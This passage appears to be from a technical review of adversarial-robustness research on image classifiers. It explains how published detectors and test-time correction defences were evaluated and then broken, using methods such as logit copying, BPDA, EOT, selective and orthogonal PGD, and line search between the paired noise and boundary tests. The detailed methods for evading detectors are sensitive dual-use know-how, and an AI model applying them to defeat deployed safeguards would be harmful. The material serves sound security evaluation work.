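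Tramèr and colleagues tried copying a clean image's logits to evade a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the predicted class loses too much of its lead over another class. Ordinary PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, so noise reduces the lead by an unusual amount. Attacks that minimise the perturbation have the opposite problem, because they stop near the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Copying the logits gives the altered image an ordinary level of confidence. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Under the copying attack, the rate was 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten, and the classifier mislabelled every image.

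The approach also worked on a more complicated defence that combined three networks, random sampling and a detector. Attacking the detector's score directly had failed. On CIFAR-10, the whole defence relied on features that another network had extracted from the image, so Tramèr and colleagues matched those features to those of a clean image from a different class. Every attack then succeeded.

Copying is probably much less effective against an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, it was hard to make such a model represent an image from one class like an image from another.

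### When the gradient is missing or random

All of these attacks need a usable gradient, and some defences contain steps that don't have one. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.47 and 0.471 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces the gradient of a step such as rounding with that of a similar smooth function. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to compute the loss. To compute the gradient, the attacker treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, so its derivative is one. The resulting direction is approximate, but the attacker can check every new image against the real defence. Yun and colleagues used BPDA to attack their own detector because one of its steps replaces raw scores with their rank among reference scores.

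Randomness causes a different problem. If the defence changes the image in a new random way each time, a gradient computed from one run may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_1, \ldots, r_n$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

Attackers need both methods against some defences, such as ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Using BPDA alone, Tramèr and colleagues reduced ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%, or to 50% for a version with adversarial training. When they also averaged the gradient over 40 random masks, accuracy fell to 15% and 32% respectively. Adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same type of network, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained model weaker.

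Attackers have to do this averaging at every step. Another defence blends the input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its designers tested it by averaging several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had mostly failed, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure at each step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The static model, without blending, had 42.5%, so almost all of the defence's apparent gain disappeared.

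EOT does not make up for a poor objective, though. Roth and colleagues had earlier tried EOT with ordinary PGD against their noise test, with little success because the attack still produced abnormal confidence. When Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the attack that copies logits, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues drop the fixed weight. In selective PGD, the attacker checks the current label before each step. If it is not yet the target $t$, the step lowers the classification loss for $t$ and ignores the detector. Once the label is $t$, the step lowers the detector's score. Each step uses only one gradient, so none of the budget goes to the detector before the label is $t$, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is much larger than the other.

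When the two gradients are strongly opposed, however, each step undoes part of the one before. Orthogonal PGD changes the direction of the step to prevent this. Let $a$ be the gradient of the classification loss for the target label, and $b$ the gradient of the detector's score. The attacker wants both quantities to fall, and repeats the following procedure:

1. Compute $a$ and $b$ at the current image, and check its label.
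2. If the label is not yet $t$, remove from $a$ the part that lies along $b$. This gives the direction $d = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b$.
3. If the label is $t$, remove from $b$ the part that lies along $a$. This gives $d = b - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\,a$.
4. Step to $x_i - \alpha d$, and project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range.

The attack succeeds when the image has label $t$ and its detector score is at or below the threshold.

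Suppose, for example, that the attacker wants to increase both objectives, that their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and that the attacker has met the first demand but not the second. A step changes each objective by approximately the dot product of that objective's gradient with the step.

| Step | Direction | Change in first objective | Change in second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second gradient alone (selective) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.80 | +1.00 |
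| Sum of the gradients | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Second gradient made orthogonal to the first | (0, 0.6) | 0 | +0.36 |

The selective step makes the most progress on the second objective but may well stop the image from meeting the first. The sum improves both, although the attacker doesn't need more progress on the first. The orthogonal step makes all of its gain on the second objective, which is still unmet. The orthogonal direction is slightly shorter than the sum (0.60 versus 0.63), so its advantage doesn't come from a longer step.

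The orthogonal direction is a weighted sum of the two gradients, since $(0, 0.6)$ equals the second gradient plus 0.8 times the first. Orthogonal PGD in effect recalculates the weight at every step. In the earlier linear example with no slack, it would find the best weight, $\cos\theta$. Recalculating matters for a detector like the one by Yun and colleagues, where the angle between the gradients changed greatly during the attack.

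The first objective is guaranteed to stay the same only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the image changes. If the gradients are exactly opposed, nothing remains after the subtraction and the attack stalls. Taking the sign of each component, as PGD usually does for an L-infinity budget, can also change the objective that was meant to stay fixed. For example, making the first gradient orthogonal to the second gives $(0.36, 0.48)$, which leaves the second objective unchanged, but taking signs turns this into a step of $(1, 1)$, which lowers the second objective by 0.2.

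### Results against real detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two methods on four detectors, one of which relied on trapdoors. The other three look for different signs of tampering:

- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) uses a second network, trained to recognise adversarial images from the activity inside the classifier.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which sees a transformed version of the image.
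- The SPAM detector borrows from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images. It measures how differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another.

For each image, they chose a wrong label at random as the target. The table gives success rates at a false positive rate of 5%. The budgets are measured in the L-infinity norm, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Detector and dataset | Designers' tests, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 | Selective, 0.031 |
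|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| SID, CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| SPAM, ImageNet | 3% | 99% | not run | 100% | not run |

At the larger budget, the attacks reduced accuracy to 0% with a detection rate of 0%. Every tested image had a feasible perturbation, even when the target label was fixed in advance, so whatever conflict these detectors created was too weak to protect any of the images.

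Results were less uniform at the smaller budget, where Orthogonal PGD succeeded against DLA in only 37% of cases and the simpler selective PGD succeeded in 83%. Someone who had run only Orthogonal PGD would have concluded that DLA protected most images. The experiment doesn't establish whether a feasible perturbation existed for the 17% that survived selective PGD.

Bryniarski and colleagues also moved the threshold until the detectors rejected half of all clean images, which would make the detectors useless in practice. At the larger budget, orthogonal PGD still succeeded in 72% of attacks on DLA, 98% on SID and 62% on SPAM. The SPAM result is for their own rebuilt version of that detector. They replaced its original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network and used a smooth approximation to get gradients through its rounding step.

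They discourage others from applying the method blindly, since a different defence may call for a different attack.

### Training the detector on these attacks

Defenders can use the same attacks to train a detector. RADAR, the method in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024), applies adversarial training to the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. It starts with a detector that already recognises ordinary PGD images almost perfectly. Each training round runs orthogonal PGD against the classifier and the current detector together, mixes the resulting images with an equal number of clean ones, and updates the detector to tell them apart. The classifier still gives clean images the same labels, but the detector can reject some of them.

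They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and 50 classes from ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Before the additional training, orthogonal PGD succeeded in 84% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 98% on each of the other two datasets, averaged over the six designs. Afterwards, it succeeded in at most 5% of attacks on any design, and selective PGD in at most 6%. The detectors also worked well when the attacker targeted a classifier other than the one used in training.

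The same experiments give reason to doubt these remarkable numbers. When Lapid and colleagues increased the budget, attacks generally succeeded less often. In their comparison with other detectors, robust accuracy under orthogonal PGD rose from 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255. An ideal attacker can never do worse with a larger budget, so the attacks must have missed perturbations that worked at smaller budgets.

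The step size may be part of the reason. In the main experiments it was 0.03, almost half the budget of 0.063, which makes it hard to search precisely. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss soon stopped improving and stayed far higher than before the training. They interpret this as greater resilience, but gradient masking can produce the same pattern.

RADAR's evaluation used only ordinary, selective and orthogonal PGD, and the detector had already been trained on images from ordinary and orthogonal PGD. The evaluation did not include multi-targeted attacks, feature adversaries or attacks that work without gradients. The detectors by Yin and colleagues were also adversarially trained, but the multi-targeted attack still removed much of their reported robustness. No outside group appears to have published a similar test of RADAR, so its reported accuracy is best read as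 an upper limit on its robustness.

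## Can a noise test and a boundary test together catch every attack?

The detector by Yu and colleagues is the clearest attempt to combine two tests so that evading one means failing the other. Its noise test is meant to catch adversarial images that lie just inside the wrong class, and its boundary test is meant to catch those deep inside it. The defence works only if no adversarial image between these extremes can pass both tests.

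### What the detector measures

A natural image can resist random noise and still lie a few gradient steps from another class because it has so many dimensions. The regions where the classifier errs are close to the image and can be reached by following a gradient, but they cover such a small share of the directions around it that random noise almost never lands in one.

Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. The detector receives an image $x$, which may be clean or altered, and takes three measurements. Criterion C1 is the noise test:

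$$\Delta(x) = \|p(x) - p(x+\eta)\|_1, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$\Delta$ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities when each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise $\eta$. If the noise lowers "cat" from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises "dog" from 0.1 to 0.3, then $\Delta$ is 0.4. Yu and colleagues chose noise levels that barely affect clean images, with $\sigma = 0.1$ for ImageNet and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

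Criterion C2 is the boundary test. The detector itself attacks the image with PGD and counts the steps until the label changes. It does this in two ways:

$$K_t(x) = \min\{k : f(A_k(x,c)) = c\}, \qquad K_u(x) = \min\{k : f(B_k(x)) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here $A_k(x,c)$ is the image after $k$ steps towards some other class $c$, and $B_k(x)$ is the image after $k$ steps away from its current label. Criterion C2t (targeted) uses the first count, and C2u (untargeted) uses the second. For C2t on ImageNet, the detector takes up to 200 steps of size 0.005 and can change each pixel value by at most 0.03.

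Each measurement has its own threshold, and the detector rejects the image if any one of them is too high:

$$\Delta(x) > \varphi_1 \quad \text{or} \quad K_t(x) > \varphi_t \quad \text{or} \quad K_u(x) > \varphi_u$$

To pass, an image must therefore keep its probabilities steady under noise and still change its label after a few well-aimed steps.

### How escaping one test leads into the other

An attacker who faces only the noise test can defeat it by including random noise in the attack and minimising the average change the noise causes. Yu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet images, using up to 400 gradient steps per image. After about 100 steps, the $\Delta$ values of the attacked images began to overlap with those of natural images and then fell below them.

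The attack had achieved this by pushing the images deeper into the wrong class. At about the same point, the number of steps needed to reach another class started to rise. By step 400, the 30th-to-70th percentile ranges of $K_t$ for natural and altered images hardly overlapped. By contrast, images from an attack that ignored the detector stayed close to a boundary and passed C2t, but C1 separated them perfectly from natural images.

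### The designers' own attack

Yu and colleagues then attacked all three criteria at once. Their attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$J = \lambda J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_4$$

The first term, $J_1$, is an ordinary loss for getting the label $t$. The second, $J_2 = \mathbb{E}_\eta\,\|p(x') - p(x'+\eta)\|_1$, is the average noise response, included so that $x'$ passes C1.

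The step counts in C2 are whole numbers, which give an optimiser nothing to follow, so the other two terms look just one step ahead. With $L(x,c)$ for the cross-entropy loss for label $c$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, they are

$$J_3 = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq t}\big[L(x' - \alpha \nabla L(x',c),\, c)\big], \qquad J_4 = -L(x' + \alpha \nabla L(x',t),\, t)$$

$J_3$ is small if a single step towards a randomly chosen class $c$ produces the label $c$, which helps with C2t. $J_4$ is small if a single step away from $t$ changes the label from $t$ to something else, which helps with C2u. Both terms already contain a gradient, so Yu and colleagues approximated their derivatives with BPDA. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 so that the attack would fool the classifier almost every time.

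They ran six versions of this attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, combining each of two losses for $J_1$ (cross-entropy and the margin loss) with three learning rates, which control how far the optimiser moves at each step. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, which is about three times the common 8/255 and often large enough to distort the image visibly.

On ImageNet, the defence detected the most successful version of the attack 49% of the time at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% of the time at 10%. Feature Squeezing, an older detector that compares predictions before and after simple image processing, caught at most 0.3% of comparable attacks at the 20% false positive rate.

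The learning rate largely determined which test caught the attack. These are the detection rates on ImageNet for the cross-entropy version, with every detector set to reject 20% of clean images:

| Learning rate | C1 alone | C2t alone | C2u alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

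At the lowest learning rate, the attack did not reduce the noise response enough, and C1 caught most of the images. At the highest, it passed C1 but went too deep for C2t. (The combined detector can do worse than its best single test because three tests have three chances to reject a clean image. Each threshold must then be looser to keep the total at 20%.)

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker, with worst-case detection of 37.4% at a false positive rate of 20% and 18.7% at 10%. Random rejection at the 10% rate would detect 10%. Yu and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10 fits neither assumption well. Their classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the smaller images lie relatively farther from the decision boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

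They also concede that the detector is slow and rejects many clean images. A clean ImageNet picture takes about five seconds to check, and C2u accounts for roughly 90% of that time, although it caught almost none of the attacks in the table. They included C2u mainly to stop untargeted attacks. They claim only that the detector makes white-box attacks harder, not that it can withstand all of them.

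### Warning signs in the results

Yu and colleagues tested their defence more extensively than most designers did at the time. They tried a smaller budget, untargeted attacks, an attack that uses no gradients, and a slower version that computes the derivatives of $J_3$ and $J_4$ directly. They suggested that their main attack might be the best possible one that relies on gradients alone, but some of their own results make this hard to believe.

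An attack that drops $J_3$ and $J_4$ makes no attempt to pass the boundary test, which accounts for two of the full detector's three criteria. If those terms worked as intended, dropping them should make the attack easier to detect. With cross-entropy, it did. But with the margin loss, dropping them reduced the full detector's detection rate on ImageNet from 80.9% to 51.2% at a learning rate of 0.1, and from 71.8% to 60.4% at 0.03. In these settings, the extra terms hindered the optimiser.

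The worst-case figure also assumes that the attacker uses the same version of the attack on every image. A white-box attacker can run all six versions on each image, check the results against the detector and submit any that passes. If detections of the six versions on ImageNet were independent, the detector would catch all six for only about 6% of images. They are surely not independent, so the true figure may well be higher, but it cannot exceed 49%.

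Yu and colleagues plotted the four terms over 50 steps to support their claim that the criteria are "mutually exclusive". The noise term rose, then returned to its starting level, while $J_3$ stayed high, so their optimiser got past the noise test but not the boundary test.

### How the defence broke

Tramèr and colleagues doubted from the start that anyone could minimise such a complicated sum. Only $J_1$ had an adjustable weight, and they suspected that this term would dominate the other three.

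Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector, images made with the cross-entropy loss escaped detection 8.5% of the time, and images made with the margin loss escaped 32% of the time. This gap is unusual because the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other.

The explanation was in the released code, which left out the sign function of standard PGD, so the step size depended on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient's length can be around 1 when two classes are almost tied and $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident. The gradient of the margin loss varies much less. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that the omission was deliberate. Their paper describes attacks that use Adam, an optimiser that rescales its own steps, so it is unclear how much the missing sign weakened those attacks.

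The omission also affected the detector, which uses the number of PGD steps as a stand-in for distance to the boundary. With a step size of 0.005 and a gradient of length $10^{-5}$, one step moves the image by an L2 distance of $5 \times 10^{-8}$. At that rate, all 200 steps cover only $10^{-5}$. Two images at the same distance from the boundary can have very different step counts because the classifier is more confident about one of them.

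The settings for C2u fit this account. On ImageNet, the detector used a step size of 0.2 while limiting the total change to 0.03 per pixel value. If it had used the sign of the gradient, the first step would have exceeded that limit. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have been stronger with standard PGD.

Their own attack avoids the four-term loss. It first runs 100 steps of standard PGD to find an image $x'$ that the classifier puts in a wrong class with high confidence. This image resists noise but is probably too deep to pass the boundary test. The attack then looks for a better position on the straight line between the original image and $x'$:

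$$x_s = x + s\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s=0$ this is the original image, and at $s=1$ it is $x'$. Every point on the line stays within the budget, because its perturbation is $s$ times one that was already small enough.

A first version tried 1,000 positions on the line. It took several minutes per image, since the detector runs PGD every time it checks a position, and it sometimes missed a solution that a finer search would have found. Tramèr and colleagues therefore switched to a binary search, which starts in the middle of the line and halves the remaining stretch each time:

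1. If the image fails the noise test but passes the boundary test, it is too close to the boundary, so the search moves towards $x'$.
2. If it passes the noise test but fails the boundary test, it is too deep, so the search moves back towards the original.
3. If it fails both, the attack generates a new $x'$ and starts again.
4. If it passes both and has a wrong label, the attack has succeeded.

(The published description appears to have the first two moves reversed, since $s=0$ is the original image.) The label matters in the last step because the original image normally passes both tests too. Ten halvings narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line, so the search needs roughly ten checks instead of the first version's 1,000.

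The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to below 1% on ImageNet, within the budget Yu and colleagues chose. The detector caught none of the adversarial images.

### Why there was room between the tests

A linear classifier shows why an image can pass both tests. Suppose an altered image lies on the wrong side of the boundary, at L2 distance $r$ from it. Gaussian noise on $d$ pixel values has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but its component towards the boundary is typically about $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, the noise restores the original label about once in 740 tries.

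A PGD step with the sign is far more efficient, because it moves every pixel value in the most useful direction. If all pixel values matter equally to the classifier, a step of size $\alpha$ brings the image closer to the boundary by $\alpha\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step of 0.005 covers a distance of about 1.94. If the noise test requires a distance of at least $3\sigma$ and the boundary test allows at most $K$ steps, the image passes both when

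$$3\sigma \;\le\; r \;\le\; K\alpha\sqrt{d}$$

Even if the detector allows only one step, an attack at any distance from 0.3 to 1.94 passes. Stricter thresholds could close this gap, but in this simple model they would also reject every natural image.

In real networks, the usable stretch of the line can be much shorter than this. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes had to divide the line into more than 1,000 positions to find it, but they did find it for every CIFAR-10 image they attacked and for nearly every ImageNet image.

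The detector therefore had only the second of the three senses of conflict, in which a small step towards one goal is a step away from the other. Moving an image deeper makes the noise test easier to pass and the boundary test harder, as the gradients of Yu's loss terms suggested. But the feasible set was not empty. The two demands also did not seriously compete for the budget, because an image that is too deep can move back towards the original, which makes the perturbation smaller. The position of the image had to fall within a certain range, like the number $a$ in the earlier example, which had to be above 0.5 and no higher than 0.7. A gradient method that keeps overshooting such a range can easily make the task look impossible.

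### A single noise test with the same weakness

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a related detector a few months earlier, the one that attackers later evaded by copying a clean image's logits. The detector has no separate boundary test, but its noise test also catches images that are too close to the boundary or too deep in the wrong class.

If the classifier labels an image $y$, its lead over another class $i$ is $z_y(x) - z_i(x)$, the difference between their logits. The detector adds noise many times and measures how much of this lead disappears on average:

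$$D_i(x) = \big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

The noise test rescales the result using the mean and spread for clean images, separately for each pair of classes. If the predicted class loses too much of its lead over some class $i$, then $i$ is also a good guess at the true label, because noise tends to push an adversarial image back towards its true class. Roth and colleagues describe such images as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class.

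The detector caught 99.1% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to evade it, while rejecting only 0.2% of clean images. A version that also corrected the labels classified 92.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 2.6% for the classifier alone. The 71.4% detection rate mentioned earlier, at a false positive rate of 4.5%, came from a test in which the attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at every step. Roth and colleagues concluded from this test that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

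Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two parts of the formula separately. An image just past the boundary might have a lead of 1, which noise turns into an average of −4, a loss of 5. An abnormally large lead of 30 may fall to 22, a loss of 8. An ordinary lead of 8 that falls to 7 loses only 1. Copying a clean image's logits produces images like the last one, which is why it defeated the detector.

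Roth and colleagues had themselves found a reason to expect such images. They measured the distance to the nearest decision boundary along the straight line from each natural image to its adversarial version. The average L2 distance was 0.27 for the natural images and 0.37 for the adversarial ones, a fairly small difference. The label changed, on average, 43% of the way along the line, so more than half of the line lay in the wrong class, at a range of depths an attacker could choose from. Tramèr and colleagues later searched the same kind of line to break the paired tests.

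A second group broke the detector independently. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, averaged the logits of clean images in each class, once without noise ($m_t$ for class $t$) and once with it ($m'_t$). Their attack moves an image's logits towards both averages for the target class:

$$\min_{x'}\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|z(x') - m_t\|_2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\|z(x'+\eta) - m'_t\|_2$$

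On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these images at a false positive rate of 5%. When an attack only averaged an ordinary loss over noise, the detector caught between 49% and 88% of its images, depending on the noise level.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defence. They trained a small neural network to recognise adversarial images from their logits with and without noise. When they trained it on images from their new attack, it caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed at this network reduced that to 1.7%. Many rounds of attacking and retraining produced a detector that caught only 2.9%. Lapid and colleagues reported the opposite for RADAR, which they trained in a similar way. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that no detector based on logits can be robust. Their experiments cover one network and one dataset, so they support a narrower claim,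 but they suggest that the problem was not just a poorly chosen threshold.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) later checked whether the original attack on this detector had been strong enough to justify its conclusions. They modified the classifier so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then measured how often the attack found one. The attack by Roth and colleagues succeeded less often than the 95% required to pass, while the later attack that broke the defence passed. Zimmermann and colleagues did not run this check on the paired tests by Yu and colleagues.

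The 2025 detector by Yun and colleagues also pairs a stability test with a second test. It measures how unstable the network's output is, but replaces the older design's count of steps to the boundary with a check for inconsistencies between layers.

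## Does having to keep an image's natural structure weaken an attack?

The paired tests of Yu and colleagues reject suspicious images, but Mao and colleagues try to repair them. They use a self-supervised task, meaning one whose right answer is known without anyone labelling the image. One example is guessing how far a program has rotated a photograph, since the program sets the angle. A defender can run such a task on any incoming image, and Mao and colleagues expect an attacker who protects the task's result to have less budget left for causing a wrong label.

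### How the correction works

Mao and colleagues use a contrastive task. The defence makes several randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the image. It takes the classifier's features for each copy, just before the logits, and passes them through a small extra network that outputs a list of numbers $z$. Two copies of the same image should get similar lists, and copies of different images should not. For a copy $i$ and a second copy $j$ of the same image, the loss is

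$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

averaged over all such pairs. The sum over $k$ includes copies of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.2. Suppose there is one matching copy, with a cosine of 0.9, and one copy of another image, with a cosine of 0.1. The loss is then about 0.02. If an attack lowers the first cosine to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.13.

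Mao and colleagues trained the extra network only on clean images. Attacks on the classifier raised $\mathcal{L}_s$ even though the attacker had not aimed at it. The defence therefore takes the incoming image $x'$ and searches for a correction that lowers the loss again:

$$r(x') = \arg\min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon_v} \mathcal{L}_s(x' + r)$$

The correction $r$ starts as random noise. The defence updates it with 40 gradient steps, bringing it back within the permitted range after each one. The correction's budget $\epsilon_v$ is twice the attacker's, so it is 16/255 when the attacker's is 8/255. The classifier then labels the corrected image $x' + r$. The defence corrects every image because it cannot detect which ones an attacker has changed.

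On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, the correction raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 34.4%. The gains were smaller on adversarially trained networks. For example, the accuracy of one rose from 62.3% to 64.6% under 50-step PGD. On average, the correction reduced the distance between the attacked image's features and the clean image's features by only about 10%. All these figures come from attacks that did not take the correction into account.

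### The attack the designers tried

To model an attacker who knows about the defence, Mao and colleagues subtracted the contrastive loss from the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_c$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_c(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_s(x+\delta)$$

They used this attack for the sweep of weights described earlier. These are some of the 50-step results for the two models:

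| Weight $\lambda$ | Model 1 alone | Model 1 with correction | Model 2 alone | Model 2 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 54.6% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 55.4% | 56.8% | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 64.6% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

At a weight of 4 the correction no longer helps, and at 10 it does harm. But even with the correction, accuracy is lowest at a weight of zero, so Mao and colleagues thought the attacker should ignore the defence.

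The sweep is decent evidence that keeping the contrastive loss low costs this attack something. However, the attacker does not have to keep it low. The defence never rejects an image for having a high contrastive loss, and all that counts is the label after the correction. The attacker needs only

$$f\big(x + \delta + r(x+\delta)\big) \neq y$$

A low contrastive loss may help the attacker meet this one demand, because it leaves the correction less to change, but the attacker can also look for an image that the correction itself moves into a wrong class.

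A perturbed image A might have a margin of −3, which the correction raises to 0.5, so the final label is right. Another perturbed image, B, might have a margin of 0.2, which the correction lowers to −0.4, so the final label is wrong and the defence fails. With a weight of zero, the weighted-sum attack would choose A over B, and no other weight directs it to images like B, because neither term includes the correction $r$. Mao and colleagues varied $\lambda$ but attacked the static model every time.

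They had considered an attack that includes the correction, but they expected its gradients to be unstable, so they derived the weighted sum as a substitute. The derivation in the appendix starts with the classification loss of the corrected image, but the correction then drops out of that term without explanation and is absent from the final formula. They still call the result "theoretically the optimal adaptive white-box attack".

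Images like B occur in real data. Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022), in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, applied the same kind of correction to unattacked CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 86.6%. The correction therefore changed the classification of at least 3% of the test images from right to wrong.

### A theorem about a ceiling

Mao and colleagues also offer an information-theoretic argument. Let $Y$ be the true class, $X_a$ the attacked image and $Y^{(s)}$ the right answer to the self-supervised task. They make three assumptions:

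- The classes are equally common.
- The classifier does better than chance.
- The conditional mutual information $I(Y; Y^{(s)} \mid X_a)$ is positive, which means that the right answer to the task reveals something about the class that the attacked image does not.

They then prove that using the right answer strictly raises an upper bound on accuracy and does not reduce the lower bound.

The upper bound comes from Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's error rate $e$ to the information $I$ that it has about the class. For $n$ classes,

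$$H(Y) - I \;\le\; H(e) + e \log(n-1)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything and $H(e)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that lands on "error" with probability $e$. With ten equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is 3.32 bits. A classifier with 2 bits of information must be wrong at least 19% of the time, and one with 2.5 bits at least 11% of the time. The extra half bit raises the ceiling on accuracy from 81% to 89%. A network with 40% accuracy is compatible with both ceilings, so a higher one does not guarantee any robustness.

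The lower-bound claim is also weaker than it looks, because its proof relies on the idea that additional information cannot make predictions worse. This is true of an ideal predictor, which can ignore whatever it doesn't need. But the defence gives a changed image to a fixed network, and the fall in accuracy on clean images shows that the network's predictions can get worse.

The third assumption is doubtful for the contrastive task in particular. The correct answer in that task is a list of which copies came from the same image. The list is fixed when the defence makes the copies, and it is the same whether the image shows a cat or a truck, so it carries no information about the class.

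The defence calculates the correction from the attacked image, fixed network weights, random draws and unrelated images, so by the data processing inequality, the corrected image cannot contain more information about the class than the attacked image did. The correction could still make the existing information easier for this network to use, but only an experiment can show whether it does so under attack.

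### What happened when others attacked the correction

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They studied nine defences, including this one, that perform optimisation or another iterative calculation for each test image. They rebuilt this defence on the second of the two models above, with 40 correction steps and an attacker budget of 8/255.

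They first made a transfer attack, computing the perturbations against the static model and then submitting the images to the full defence. Next they attacked the full defence directly. At each step they ran the real correction, used BPDA to treat it as the identity when computing the gradient, and averaged over 16 random runs. Both attacks used AutoPGD, a variant of PGD.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
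|---|---|
| Static model, attacked directly | 59.4% |
| Full defence, transfer attack | 63.9% |
| Full defence, attacked directly | 58.4% |
| Full defence, attacked directly, random seed fixed | 56.4% |

The transfer attack nearly matched the 63.8% that Mao and colleagues reported for their own strongest attack. Under the direct attack, the defence's gain of 4.5 percentage points became a loss of one point. Croce and colleagues conclude that the defence weakens the model, but a one-point difference is small, so it is safer to conclude that the defence added nothing. Fixing the random seed removed another two points, so randomness in the correction had been protecting some images.

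Two details of the set-up could have affected these numbers. Croce and colleagues processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the experiment on one graphics processor, and the smaller batches may have hurt the defence. The released code also took the "other images" for the contrastive loss from the same batch, so an attacker who controlled the batch also controlled those images. To check whether this was unfair, Croce and colleagues wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the defence did not improve on the static model even under transfer attacks. The original gain may therefore have depended on comparing attacked images with one another.

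The correction is also expensive. In these tests, labelling an image took 407 times as long as with the static model.

### Why the strongest attack looked weakest

Mao and colleagues also tested their defence with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. Against the static model, AutoAttack was stronger than 50-step PGD, leaving 60.2% accuracy compared with 62.3%. With the correction, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (67.8%) than under PGD (64.6%), so the stronger attack appeared to be easier to repair.

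Croce and colleagues found the reason in AutoAttack's default settings. AutoAttack returns the original image if it fails to find an adversarial example or if the model already mislabels the clean image. The model gets about 90% of clean images right and AutoAttack fails on about 60%, so only about 30% of the images that Mao and colleagues submitted to their defence were perturbed.

This setting is harmless when the attacker and the evaluator use the same model, because a failed attack counts as a correct label either way. It matters in a transfer attack, because a perturbation that narrowly fails against the static model may still succeed against the defence. When Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging perturbation for every image, the accuracy of their rebuilt version fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. The same change had a larger effect on an unrelated defence by Kang and colleagues, which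 adds a layer designed to settle into stable states. Its accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of its static model.

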